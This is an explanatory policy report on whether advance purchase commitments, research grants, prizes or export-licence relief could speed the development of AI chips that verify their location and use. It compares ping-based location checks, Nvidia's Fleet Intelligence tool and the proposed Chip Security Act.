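# Advance purchase commitments for verifiable and governable AI chips

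## What an advance purchase commitment is and what verifiable chips do

An advance purchase commitment is a binding promise to buy a stated quantity of a product at a stated price once the product meets a stated standard. The buyer is usually a government or a foundation, and the product usually does not exist yet or exists only in small numbers. Funders have made such promises for vaccines, cargo flights to the International Space Station and the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. In June 2026 the UK government promised to be an early customer for new AI chips.

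A verifiable chip is an AI chip that can give outsiders trustworthy evidence about its location, software or use. A promise to buy such chips might bring them into use sooner, but the economics of such promises grew out of work on vaccines, and the chip market is very different from the vaccine market.

### Paying for work and paying for results

Suppose a province has 20,000 village wells, some contaminated with arsenic, and nobody makes a cheap sensor to show which. A small firm believes it could develop one for $3 million and then make each sensor for $20. Push funding, such as a research grant or tax credit, would pay the firm for the work before any result, while pull funding would pay for the result after delivery. The economists Arnesen and Glennerster explain in *Market Shaping to Combat Climate Change* that push funding is weak because applicants know much more than the funder about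 their own prospects and have every reason to exaggerate them. Pull funding leaves the firm to judge its own prospects, and the firm earns nothing if it fails.

The province has five options:

| Instrument | What the province does | If no sensor ever works |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Pays the firm $3 million to try | The province loses the money |
| Prize | Offers $4 million to the first firm whose sensor passes a written test | The firms that tried bear the loss |
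| Ordinary order | Buys sensors already on sale, at the going price | There is nothing to order |
| Legal mandate | Requires every well owner to fit a sensor by a set date, at the owner's cost | Owners cannot comply, and the province has to postpone the law |
| Advance purchase commitment | Signs a contract now to buy 20,000 sensors at $200 each once they pass a written test | The firms that tried bear the loss |

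If the firm succeeds, the commitment would bring it $4 million, or $3.6 million after manufacturing costs. Development costs $3 million, so the investment is worthwhile only if the firm thinks its chance of success is above five in six. Less confident firms would stay away, so the province would not need to identify them.

A $4 million prize would attract much the same firms, but the province would end up with one working sensor and no supply of them. That sensor might also not suit the province's needs. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, warn that a prize can reward a product that meets the technical requirements but doesn't work for the people meant to use it. Arnesen and Glennerster give the example of a low-carbon cement that meets every target for emissions, price and strength but sets too slowly for builders to use. A plain purchase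 commitment has the same flaw, since the province must buy any product that meets the requirements.

An advance market commitment (AMC) is an advance purchase commitment meant partly to deal with this. Any qualifying supplier can take part, and suppliers receive the subsidy only when users choose to buy. In the province, each village would pay $20 of its own money per sensor, and the province would add a $180 top-up for each of the first 20,000 sensors. After that, the seller would have to keep selling at a capped price, called the tail price, of perhaps $25. If the sensor passes its tests but villagers find it useless and don't buy it, the top-ups stay in the fund.

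The seller gives up some security in exchange. Under the plain commitment, the firm knows it will sell 20,000 sensors; under the AMC, its sales depend on whether villages want them. The firm may also have to share the subsidy. If two firms qualify and split the $3.6 million in top-ups, neither recovers what it spent on development. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, accept that for products far from completion, rewarding several entrants weakens the incentive to be first and may raise the total cost substantially. The three economists helped design the first AMC, for a pneumococcal vaccine, so they are not neutral, but they present AMCs as a supplement to push funding, not a replacement.

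### Why the sensor might never appear

When a village tests its well, neighbours who draw on the same groundwater benefit from the warning without paying for it. Rival firms also gain, because they can copy the sensor's design, hire away its engineers, or learn that a cheap sensor is possible. Economists call the benefits to neighbours externalities and the benefits to other innovators spillovers. The inventor isn't paid for either, so it has too little reason to invent. Arnesen and Glennerster cite an estimate by Jones and Summers that the average dollar of research spending in the United States yields between $5 and $20 in benefits to the country. The firm that spends the dollar captures only a small part of those benefits, and a top-up pays it for some of the rest.

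The second problem, known as the hold-up problem, is about bargaining. Once the firm has spent its $3 million, the province can offer $25 a sensor. The firm should accept, because each sensor costs $20 to make, but it will then have earned only $100,000 on its $3 million investment. A firm that expects this won't invest. Hold-up is central to Kremer and colleagues' formal model, in which a firm facing it may not develop the product at all, and builds too little capacity if it does.

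The commitment removes the problem only if the buyer cannot go back on it. Kremer and colleagues therefore have the funder put the money in escrow, where it cannot be used for anything else. They show that the basic form of the AMC gives the firm no incentive to invest if the funder can still spend the money elsewhere.

Demand may also be uncertain for ordinary commercial reasons. Villages may not bother with sensors, or a new provincial government may lose interest in wells. A guaranteed first market removes much of this risk, and Belfer Center's *Using Advance Market Commitments for Public Purpose Technology Development* treats that guarantee as the tool's main purpose. A mandate also creates demand and costs the treasury little, but it is an awkward way to get something nobody yet knows how to make.

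The guarantee has to be large relative to the investment. Arnesen and Glennerster consider a promise to buy $10 million of low-carbon cement very unlikely to bring about a new plant, which can cost up to $1 billion. If anyone collects the money, it will probably be a producer that would have made the cleaner cement anyway, in which case the commitment has no additionality.

### Technological distance

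Technological distance is how much invention a product still needs before it can reach the market. A cheap arsenic sensor is distant if a firm has only a hunch about how to make one, and close if the firm's workshop already makes 1,000 a year.

For the distant sensor, the commitment has to cover research and the risk of failure. A firm that thinks it has a one-in-three chance of success needs a payoff of $9 million after manufacturing costs to justify spending $3 million, so the price per sensor has to rise from $200 to at least $470. The specification (the written standard, with its tests, that a product must meet before the buyer pays) is also harder to write, because nobody can foresee all the ways an uninvented product might disappoint. The villages' own $20 is therefore more valuable as a check on the product. And if the sensor needs two inventions, a chemical strip from one firm and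 a cheap reader from another, the commitment pays whoever sells the finished sensor. The firm with the strip may get nothing, so it may not try to develop it.

The research for the close sensor is done, but the province lacks factories, and a simple top-up can fail to get them built. The firm with the small workshop can collect $180,000 a year for twenty years and receive the whole $3.6 million. A larger factory would bring in the same sum sooner, but if the unspent fund earns interest, the firm gains nothing by collecting earlier. Kremer and colleagues prove that in this case the basic AMC has no effect on how much capacity a monopolist builds. They propose tying each firm's share of the fund to the yearly supply it commits to.

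The Belfer Center brief favours using advance purchase commitments in fields where the basic research is complete, the milestones are clear and several firms are competing, with results expected in five to seven years. Kremer and colleagues think that targeting products further from completion might bring larger benefits overall, but expect politics to favour those close to completion. Firms with a nearly finished product lobby harder than firms with an idea, particularly for a specification that fits their own approach and shuts out rivals. Politicians also prefer results that arrive while they are in office.

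### AI accelerators and the firms that make and buy them

An AI accelerator is a chip that performs simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Training an AI model and running it afterwards (called inference) consist mostly of this arithmetic. Data centers hold thousands of these chips, but high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to an estimate cited in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

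Very few companies are involved in producing AI chips. Nvidia, the leading designer, has its chips made by TSMC in Taiwan, which uses equipment from ASML in the Netherlands and a handful of other toolmakers. The finished chips often go to companies that assemble servers before they reach the data center.

Ownership is concentrated too. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called the hyperscalers, together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google designs its own chips, which supply about three quarters of its computing power according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*; the other four rely mainly on Nvidia. Owners and users are often different companies. As of early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of the chips they used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip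 Owners*. Finding out where a chip is therefore requires information about its owner, while finding out what it is doing may require information about a tenant.

*Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a filing summary from secwatch.observer, shows that Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, including $60.1 billion from hyperscalers. Data center revenue therefore averaged roughly $1.2 billion a day. A $100 million commitment would transform the sensor firm's prospects, but it equals only about two hours of Nvidia's data center sales. It could still matter a great deal to a start-up, or to a company making a separate security device that sits beside the chip.

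Hold-up also seems less likely here. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in that quarter, so buyers are not in a position to bargain it down to cost. The risk is more plausible for the verification feature alone, since governments might be the only customers willing to pay extra for it.

Theory gives a reason to doubt that pull funding alone suits an industry with so few firms. *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation*, a preliminary draft by Sayed and Snyder (2026), finds that the cheapest mix nearly always includes some pull. But if a funder must choose one or the other, push is cheaper when there are few firms or when the funder needs to be nearly certain of success. In those conditions the funder needs almost every firm to try, and no reward that depends on success will persuade a firm with very poor odds to do so. The model assumes that firms earn nothing from the invention without the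 funder's money. That assumption fits a pure security feature better than a chip that already sells well, so the result is only a reason for caution.

### What the chips would report and what they could enforce

*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, published in December 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, observed that neither exporters nor US officials had a reliable way of knowing who held AI chips after export, or for what purpose. Three functions would each fill part of that gap.

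- **Attestation** is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it is running, which a distant party can check. A regulator could learn from it that a genuine chip was running approved software, though not how much work the chip had done.
- **Usage logging** is a tamper-resistant record of the computation a chip has performed. It would let an outsider test a developer's account of how large a training run was. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the government had to take the developers' word for the count.
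- **Location verification** is a check of a chip's physical whereabouts that does not rest on its owner's word. It could show that a chip is not in China, for example, and would reveal nothing about what the chip is computing.

O'Gara and colleagues treat "verifiable" and "governable" as separate goals. A verifiable chip only produces evidence, while a governable chip can also enforce a rule, for instance by running only while it has a valid licence. Existing products already do both. Google remotely verifies that the chips in its data centers are free of tampering, and an iPhone enforces a rule by blocking unauthorized applications. Evidence can lead to penalties through ordinary law without any switch inside the chip. A government that learns of a smuggled shipment, for example, can prosecute the smuggler. The difference matters to buyers because whoever issues the licences for a governable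 chip can stop its owner's business. A cloud company has good reason to resist that even if it would tolerate reporting. Reporting also raises objections, because a careless design could expose trade secrets or give governments a new means of surveillance.

The case for a subsidy rests mainly on externalities. The owner of a verifiable chip pays for it and gets the same computation as before, while much of the benefit goes to governments, the public, and rival developers, who have less reason to race if they can see that others are keeping to the rules. But some of the benefit is private. CNAS notes that AI developers want similar security to protect their models from theft. It also proposes that the US Commerce Department exempt chips with approved features from new export restrictions, which would reward chipmakers with market access instead of money. A purchase commitment can add less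 if these incentives already lead companies to develop and buy verifiable chips.

The functions also differ in how close they are to being ready. CNAS judged that country-level location verification could be implemented immediately, and that chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel already had many of the necessary parts. Protection against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip still needed research. A commitment for basic location checks would therefore pay mostly for the adoption of existing technology, whereas one for logs that a determined owner can't tamper with would pay mostly for developing new technology.

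Unlike a prize, an AMC tests a product by whether customers buy it, but this test is weaker for chips than for well sensors. Villagers who spend $20 on a sensor drink the water, so their purchases are some evidence that the sensor works. A cloud company that buys a verifiable chip wants fast computation and loses little if a skilled attacker can forge the chip's reports. Its purchase shows that the chip computes well but almost nothing about whether the reports are true. Assurance that they are true has to come from the specification and the people who test chips against it.

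## The proposals to buy secure AI chips in advance

In January 2024, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, recommended that the US Commerce Department use a form of advance market commitment to get more secure AI chips built. The report outlined a security module for every high-performance data center chip. The module would stop the chip from running unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required it, its operating licence was valid. The report estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to add what commercial chips still lacked, mainly protection against physical tampering.

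CNAS recommends "advance export market commitments", in which the US government would promise chipmakers future access to foreign markets if they built certain security features into chips that fall under US export controls. Unlike the UK in June 2026, the US government would not promise to buy anything. CNAS describes AMCs in the usual way in a footnote and mentions their success with vaccines, but under its own proposal the buyers would be foreign customers. CNAS can therefore say that the proposal would encourage research "without spending public money".

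In a press release issued the same day, CNAS (2024) shortened the phrase to "advance market commitments". The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which worked with CNAS on the report, did the same in its summary. Anyone who read only the press release and the summary could reasonably conclude that CNAS wanted the government to buy secure chips.

Even as a promise of market access, the recommendation is only an outline. It leaves the choice of features to the Commerce Department, which would first study who might attack the chips in each export market, and it sets no quantity, price or deadline.

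### Suggestions for an actual purchase

Advocates of prizes for AI safety have since come closer to proposing a purchase. One suggestion is a philanthropist-funded AMC for a set number of devices that would restrict existing data centers to inference. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data very quickly, so a device that limited this traffic might prevent training while still letting the data center serve users. Another is for donors to top up the price when AI labs buy tools that meet a written standard, including secure computing clusters. Neither suggestion specifies a number of units, a price or a test.

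Both proposals are motivated as much by philanthropy as by chips. Donors who have made money from AI may soon have far more to give than the few dozen serious grantmakers in AI safety can assess grants for. With pull funding, nobody has to judge each applicant. But security hardware would still need a great deal of expert judgement, because someone has to write the test and then try hard to break each device. These experts are also scarce. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports in *Preparing for AI research automation* (2026) that, by an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification.

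Governments could also encourage the development of secure AI chips through the purchases they already make. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose the flexHEG, a sealed enclosure for AI chips with a small processor that checks, and can enforce, claims about what the chips do. To create demand for it, they suggest that governments require tamper protection and attestation in the chips they buy for high-security work, provided this doesn't seriously hamper procurement. Chipmakers would learn from such a rule which features the government wants, but not how many chips it will buy.

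Petrie and colleagues also point out that there is often no existing standard, for example for tamper protection suitable for AI chips. A purchase commitment would face the same problem. The problem also extends beyond AI. The 2023 European Chips Act calls for "trusted, secure and green chips", but *Trusted Chips*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that a clear definition of a trusted chip "remains elusive".

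### The case for funding research first

Most people working on the technology have asked for research money instead. Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, two of Petrie's co-authors, do so in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay for IFP. They propose either a government programme in the style of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, or a focused research organisation, which is a temporary non-profit with a single technical goal. Either one would build a prototype and show that it works in a realistic setting. Industry would then develop the product to an open specification.

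Philanthropists have already offered smaller sums through Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) and Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to the Petrie report, gives a second estimate of the cost of a full effort.

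| Programme | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024 grant round | $1 million to $4 million | FlexHEG prototypes within 12 months |
| Longview Philanthropy, call open until June 2025 | $2 million to $10 million | Prototypes, tamper-resistant enclosures, and attempts to break existing chip security |
| Ammann and Dalrymple, proposed | About $30 million over three years | A mature prototype and agreement on standards |
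| *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, proposed | $10 million to $100 million | A working flexHEG compatible with leading AI chips |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund included a small element of pull funding in its grants. It told applicants it might offer an extra award for finishing by an agreed date, because it was willing to pay more for speed.

One argument for funding research first is that a small team can't afford the hardware it needs for experiments while it waits for a payment that depends on success. According to IFP, one top-end AI server can cost several hundred thousand dollars, and a system that fills a whole rack can cost more than $3 million. Investors might lend against a firm purchase contract, but only if they believed the device was likely to pass.

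Openness is another reason. A rival government will not trust a security device whose design it can't inspect, so Ammann and Dalrymple want the work done in public, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund requires most grantees to publish their designs and software under open licences. A company competing for a purchase contract would rather keep its design secret. The contract could require publication, but rivals could then copy the device, qualify for the same subsidy and leave the inventor with a smaller share of the money.

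The research programmes have been slow. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* predicted that a consolidated research effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In 2026, IFP found that most promising verification technologies still had no working prototype. Although this delay suggests that a buyer who signed a purchase commitment in 2024 would have found little to buy by now, it is only weak evidence against grants, because the two philanthropic rounds together offered at most $14 million, less than half of what Ammann and Dalrymple asked for.

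IFP's own plan centers on a verification consortium, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. The consortium would make grants, give researchers access to AI hardware, run prize competitions and coordinate the building of a pilot data center whose workloads outsiders could verify. IFP's verification recommendations do not include a purchase commitment. IFP justifies the public role by arguing that the technology is too far from commercialization for industry to develop on its own.

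Prizes are a form of pull funding, and IFP proposes two kinds. The simpler kind would reward well-defined technical advances, such as more efficient cryptographic proofs about AI workloads. The industry-funded ZPrize competitions are a good precedent. They paid out more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography, which proves a statement about data without revealing the data. Average speed-ups ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times. Unlike speed, however, resistance to attack is not easy to measure.

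The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes an adversarial contest in which each team would get its own small cluster of AI chips and sign mock agreements about what it may run. A team could win money by cheating without getting caught, or by proving that another team had cheated. A purchase commitment would need some test of this kind, because a checklist can't show whether a device will withstand an owner determined to defeat it. IFP concedes that no mock contest would match the efforts of a major intelligence service.

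Elsewhere in the same report, IFP does support a guaranteed customer for power lines. It wants Congress to expand a $2.5 billion US Department of Energy programme that acts as a customer for new transmission lines that might otherwise be uneconomical to finance. A guaranteed customer removes the main obstacle there because engineers already know how to build power lines, whereas most verification hardware still has to be engineered.

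### Would companies build it anyway?

Subsidies of either kind make sense only if companies would not supply verification by themselves, or would supply it too late. Ammann and Dalrymple argue that this is so. With one step that they leave implicit (the second), their argument runs:

1. Verification is partly a public good, like public safety or cybersecurity, so much of its benefit goes to people other than the chip's buyer.
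2. Buyers therefore won't pay enough to make it worth developing.
3. No existing company has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives to build it.
4. Data centers built over the next few years will hold most of the AI hardware of the future, so a technology that arrives after them will have missed its chance.

The success of confidential computing counts against the second step. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features, often including attestation, that keep data encrypted or isolated while a chip is working on it, so that even the company running the data center can't read it. Petrie and colleagues credit its development to ordinary demand for the protection of models and data. When they wrote in April 2025, the versions for AI chips could not yet handle work spread over several chips, but Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would, and Amazon was working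 on network cards that would encrypt all traffic between servers. Longview Philanthropy also reports that AI labs are hiring hardware security specialists. The labs spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, which can then be stolen as a file.

Ammann and Dalrymple say there is demand for verification across the AI industry. They compare AI today to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers held back because they couldn't tell how worn a car was. But this comparison weakens their case for a subsidy, because if an odometer helps an honest seller get a better price, the seller has a reason to pay for it.

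But these customers want protection from other parties. A bank that rents AI chips wants to keep its data from the cloud company, and an AI lab wants to keep its models from thieves. An export-control official needs protection against the chip's own owner, who has much less reason to pay for it. The owner also has physical access to the chip, and CNAS notes that commercial security features are not typically designed to resist someone with that access. The second step therefore looks weak for ordinary attestation and fairly strong for evidence that the owner can't forge. A commitment that paid for ordinary attestation would add little to what the market would supply anyway.

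The third step is hard to accept as it stands. Nvidia has the skills and certainly the money, so only its incentives are in doubt. *Technical Options* also warns that outsiders would need substantial cooperation from chip designers or data center operators to deploy a flexHEG in major data centers. A start-up could therefore win a purchase contract and still be unable to install its product.

If the fourth step is right, a three-year research programme would miss much of the construction boom, and a commitment to buy newly designed chips would probably miss more of it. The best response would be to concentrate on retrofits, which can reach chips that are already installed. For a similar reason, Longview Philanthropy prioritised mechanisms that work through firmware updates or added hardware. The suggested inference-only device would also be a retrofit.

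### Export licences as the reward

The CNAS proposal does not need a buyer because the US government can reward chipmakers by relaxing export restrictions, which reduce their sales. If it relaxes a restriction for chips that meet a security standard, the firms that developed those chips can sell more of them. CNAS lists three possible rewards: a promise not to extend controls to new countries, easier licences for lower-risk customers in China, and a shift from restrictions on whole countries to restrictions on particular users and uses.

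Tao Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, turned the idea into draft rules. The January 2025 regulations let a company in a partly restricted country import up to 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips a year, or their equivalent, without a licence. Burga thought this made smuggling too easy, because smugglers can set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars. He proposed cutting the limit to 200 in less trusted countries and keeping it at 1,700 only for chips with a "High Security" certificate.

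To earn the certificate, a chipmaker would have to show at least one of two things: that it and the government could regularly verify that the chip had not moved to a forbidden destination, or that the chip would become much less useful for activities such as training dangerous models. The protection would also have to be costly to defeat. Each certificate would cover a whole chip model, and the government could revoke it.

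Burga values 1,700 chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. At that price, a certificate would allow up to $37.5 million in additional sales to each foreign customer each year. This figure overstates the reward when chips are scarce, because the chipmaker could sell the same chips elsewhere. The reward also goes to whoever exports the chip, so a firm that makes only a security device would have to negotiate its share with Nvidia or AMD.

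Burga cites as a precedent a 2016 rule that exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. All the major US cloud companies now offer services that comply. This is good evidence that export relief can spread an existing security technology, but weaker evidence that it can lead companies to develop a new one, since strong encryption was already available in 2016.

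Burga prefers this approach to a general mandate because many features still need years of research, and a mandate could force firms to adopt them before they are commercially viable. He accepts that a mandate like the Chip Security Act's would be reasonable for simple location checks. For the less developed features, he would have officials judge each application against broad goals, since nobody can yet write a precise specification. That protects the government from a badly written standard but weakens the incentive, because a firm would have to spend years on a design without knowing whether officials would approve it.

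CNAS would consider easier licences for lower-risk Chinese customers, while Burga would offer no relief for exports to China or Russia, on the grounds that a determined state could defeat any of these mechanisms. US policy has since moved closer to the CNAS position, though without its incentive for new designs. In *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, began considering licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, subject to security requirements. But *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that only models already on sale in the United States when the rule came out are eligible, so a chipmaker can't qualify by designing a more secure chip.

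A promise of export relief is also hard to make credible, because a government can't put its future export policy in escrow as a funder can with the money for an AMC. The 1,700-chip allowance was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, never enforced it, and formally removed it in November 2026 through BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A firm that started work on a certified chip when the rule came out would have lost its expected reward after four months, while CNAS's most optimistic estimate for the engineering was 18 months.

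The November rule creates new restrictions that a future government could relax for verifiable chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and the first four were on Burga's list of less trusted destinations. BIS exempts shipments to companies headquartered in the United States if they meet reporting requirements. That exemption depends on who owns the chip, so it gives chipmakers no reason to add security features.

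## Location verification as a product to buy

Burga thinks companies could add simple location checks to their chips with little delay. Congress is now negotiating a mandate for location verification, and Nvidia has told some foreign customers that they will have to use its location software. A funder who wants chips with location verification would therefore be buying something that already partly exists.

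### How a ping-based check works

The leading method times how long a chip takes to answer a message.

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which identifies the chip. Because the number was new, nobody could have prepared the answer in advance.
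4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

The conversion uses the fact that the message has to travel both ways:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip between a landmark and a chip takes 1 millisecond, the chip is therefore within 100 km of the landmark, or within 1,000 km if it takes 10 milliseconds.

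A dishonest owner might use a radio link, which is faster than fibre. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* therefore takes the speed of light in a vacuum, 300,000 km per second, as the limit. At that speed, the same two replies place the chip within 150 km and 1,500 km of the landmark. If a landmark is 1,500 km from the nearest point in China, a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out China whatever link the owner uses. But an honest owner's chip on ordinary fibre can reply that quickly only if it is no more than 1,000 km of cable from the landmark, and cables rarely run straight. A worldwide system therefore needs landmarks in many places.

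Each reply shows only that the chip is somewhere inside a circle around the landmark. Replies to several landmarks narrow its location to where the circles overlap. Busy networks, indirect cable routes and the time the chip spends signing all make the circles larger, so a legally located chip on a bad connection can look much like a smuggled one. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is not in a forbidden country, while a slow one is only a reason to investigate.

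This reasoning holds only if the secret key has never left the chip. Suppose an owner moves a chip to China and leaves an ordinary computer near the landmark to relay messages between the two. Relaying takes time, so the chip's reply arrives too late. But if the owner has copied the key onto that computer, the computer can answer on time by itself, wherever the chip is.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a 2026 conference paper, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip could potentially extract its key. They propose recognising each GPU (the kind of AI accelerator that Nvidia sells) by features of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests, which are weak evidence of how well it would work on hundreds of thousands of chips or against an owner trying to fool it.

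### What the CSET study found

The most thorough assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. *Tracking AI Chips* evaluates whether each method of locating chips is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers considered physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite, network connections or pings, according to Feldgoise's interview with CSET's Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

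Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The other methods weren't secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. Satellite positioning is a poor choice for AI chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that the signals are too easy to fake and often can't get through a data center's walls.

To choose between the two remaining methods, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. This is good evidence for preferring pings, at least within the range of assumptions they tried, but much weaker evidence about how much smuggling a ping system would prevent. Feldgoise says that the added costs could deter some smugglers, but that "exactly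 how much is unknowable". CSET recommends pings as the main method, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results.

CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published earlier, in 2024, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was far more optimistic. It estimated that setting up a software scheme and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. At Burga's price of $25,000 each, $1 million would buy 40 H100 chips.

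Much depends on which part of the chip's system signs the reply. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a critique by Mark Dalton, sets out the three options that CSET compared:

| Where the signing happens | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Cheapest | Least secure |
| Firmware, the low-level code that controls the chip | A middle ground on cost and security | The protected area it relies on is missing from some export-controlled chips |
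| New hardware | Most secure | No help with chips already in use |

CSET favours firmware. The landmarks are a separate expense, and Dalton reports CSET's range as 39 to 500 servers.

Dalton's main objection is that the same protected area of the chip guards customers' data, and he argues that connecting it to an outside network would give attackers a way in and defeat its purpose. Attackers could also flood the landmarks with traffic, tamper with network delays, or put smuggled chips where the location estimate is too imprecise to show which side of a border they are on. That last problem is hard to fix. The network connection is a real but manageable risk, because attestation already depends on sending signed messages from the chip to distant parties. Its security depends on how well engineers write and test the extra code, and a buyer could pay for that testing.

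Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip, so a chip in Malaysia passes when a Chinese lab rents it over the internet. This gap matters in cases like that of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, US officials were investigating it for supplying American AI computing power to Chinese customers, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays CSET's warning about this gap and its estimate that pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best, too coarse to tell nearby data centers apart reliably.

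CSET also wants a BIS-certified third party to operate the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. It wants one organisation to keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even if the chip changes hands several times. Without that record, nobody could tell whether a chip that pings from Thailand is supposed to be in Norway.

### What Nvidia's own software can do

Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Fleet Intelligence lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and it covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. It uses server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*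 (2026). The tool is free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

Voltgrid News points out that in its announcement, Nvidia gave no start date, didn't list the chips covered, and didn't explain what would happen to a company that refused. The signed reports work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the older H100. A well-resourced adversary could still fake a chip's location.

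Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, over four times the 100,000 that Nvidia gives as its minimum for Fleet Intelligence. The tool has been optional until now, and smugglers had no reason to install it. The new requirement should help, although smugglers who buy through a shell company that isn't a neocloud may escape it.

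Fleet Intelligence also falls short of the independent system CSET has in mind, because Nvidia supplies the tool and its customers use it to prepare for audits. Neither gains much by discovering that chips are missing, since Nvidia wants to sell chips and its customers want to keep them.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would have required exporters of high-performance AI chips under US export controls to add "chip security mechanisms" and report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version at length. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the quoted passages are clear enough on the main points.

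Under the committee text, a security mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or physical, and the list includes periodic on-site audits or inventories as well as pings. The Commerce Department decides which mechanisms to require, and it needs to require only one. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler with enough notice could move the evidence before the auditors arrive.

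The committee also gave the Commerce Department more time:

| Requirement | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assessment of enhanced mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Enhanced mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, up to two years after the assessment |

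If the bill became law in December 2026, basic checks would be due by December 2027, and enhanced ones might not arrive until December 2030, if at all. The basic checks would have to work only as far as practicable, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. A chipmaker would therefore not have to invent anything to meet the first deadline.

The bill is about verifiable chips, not governable ones. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that it may not be read as requiring kill switches or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside permitted locations. The group also says that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of a problem.

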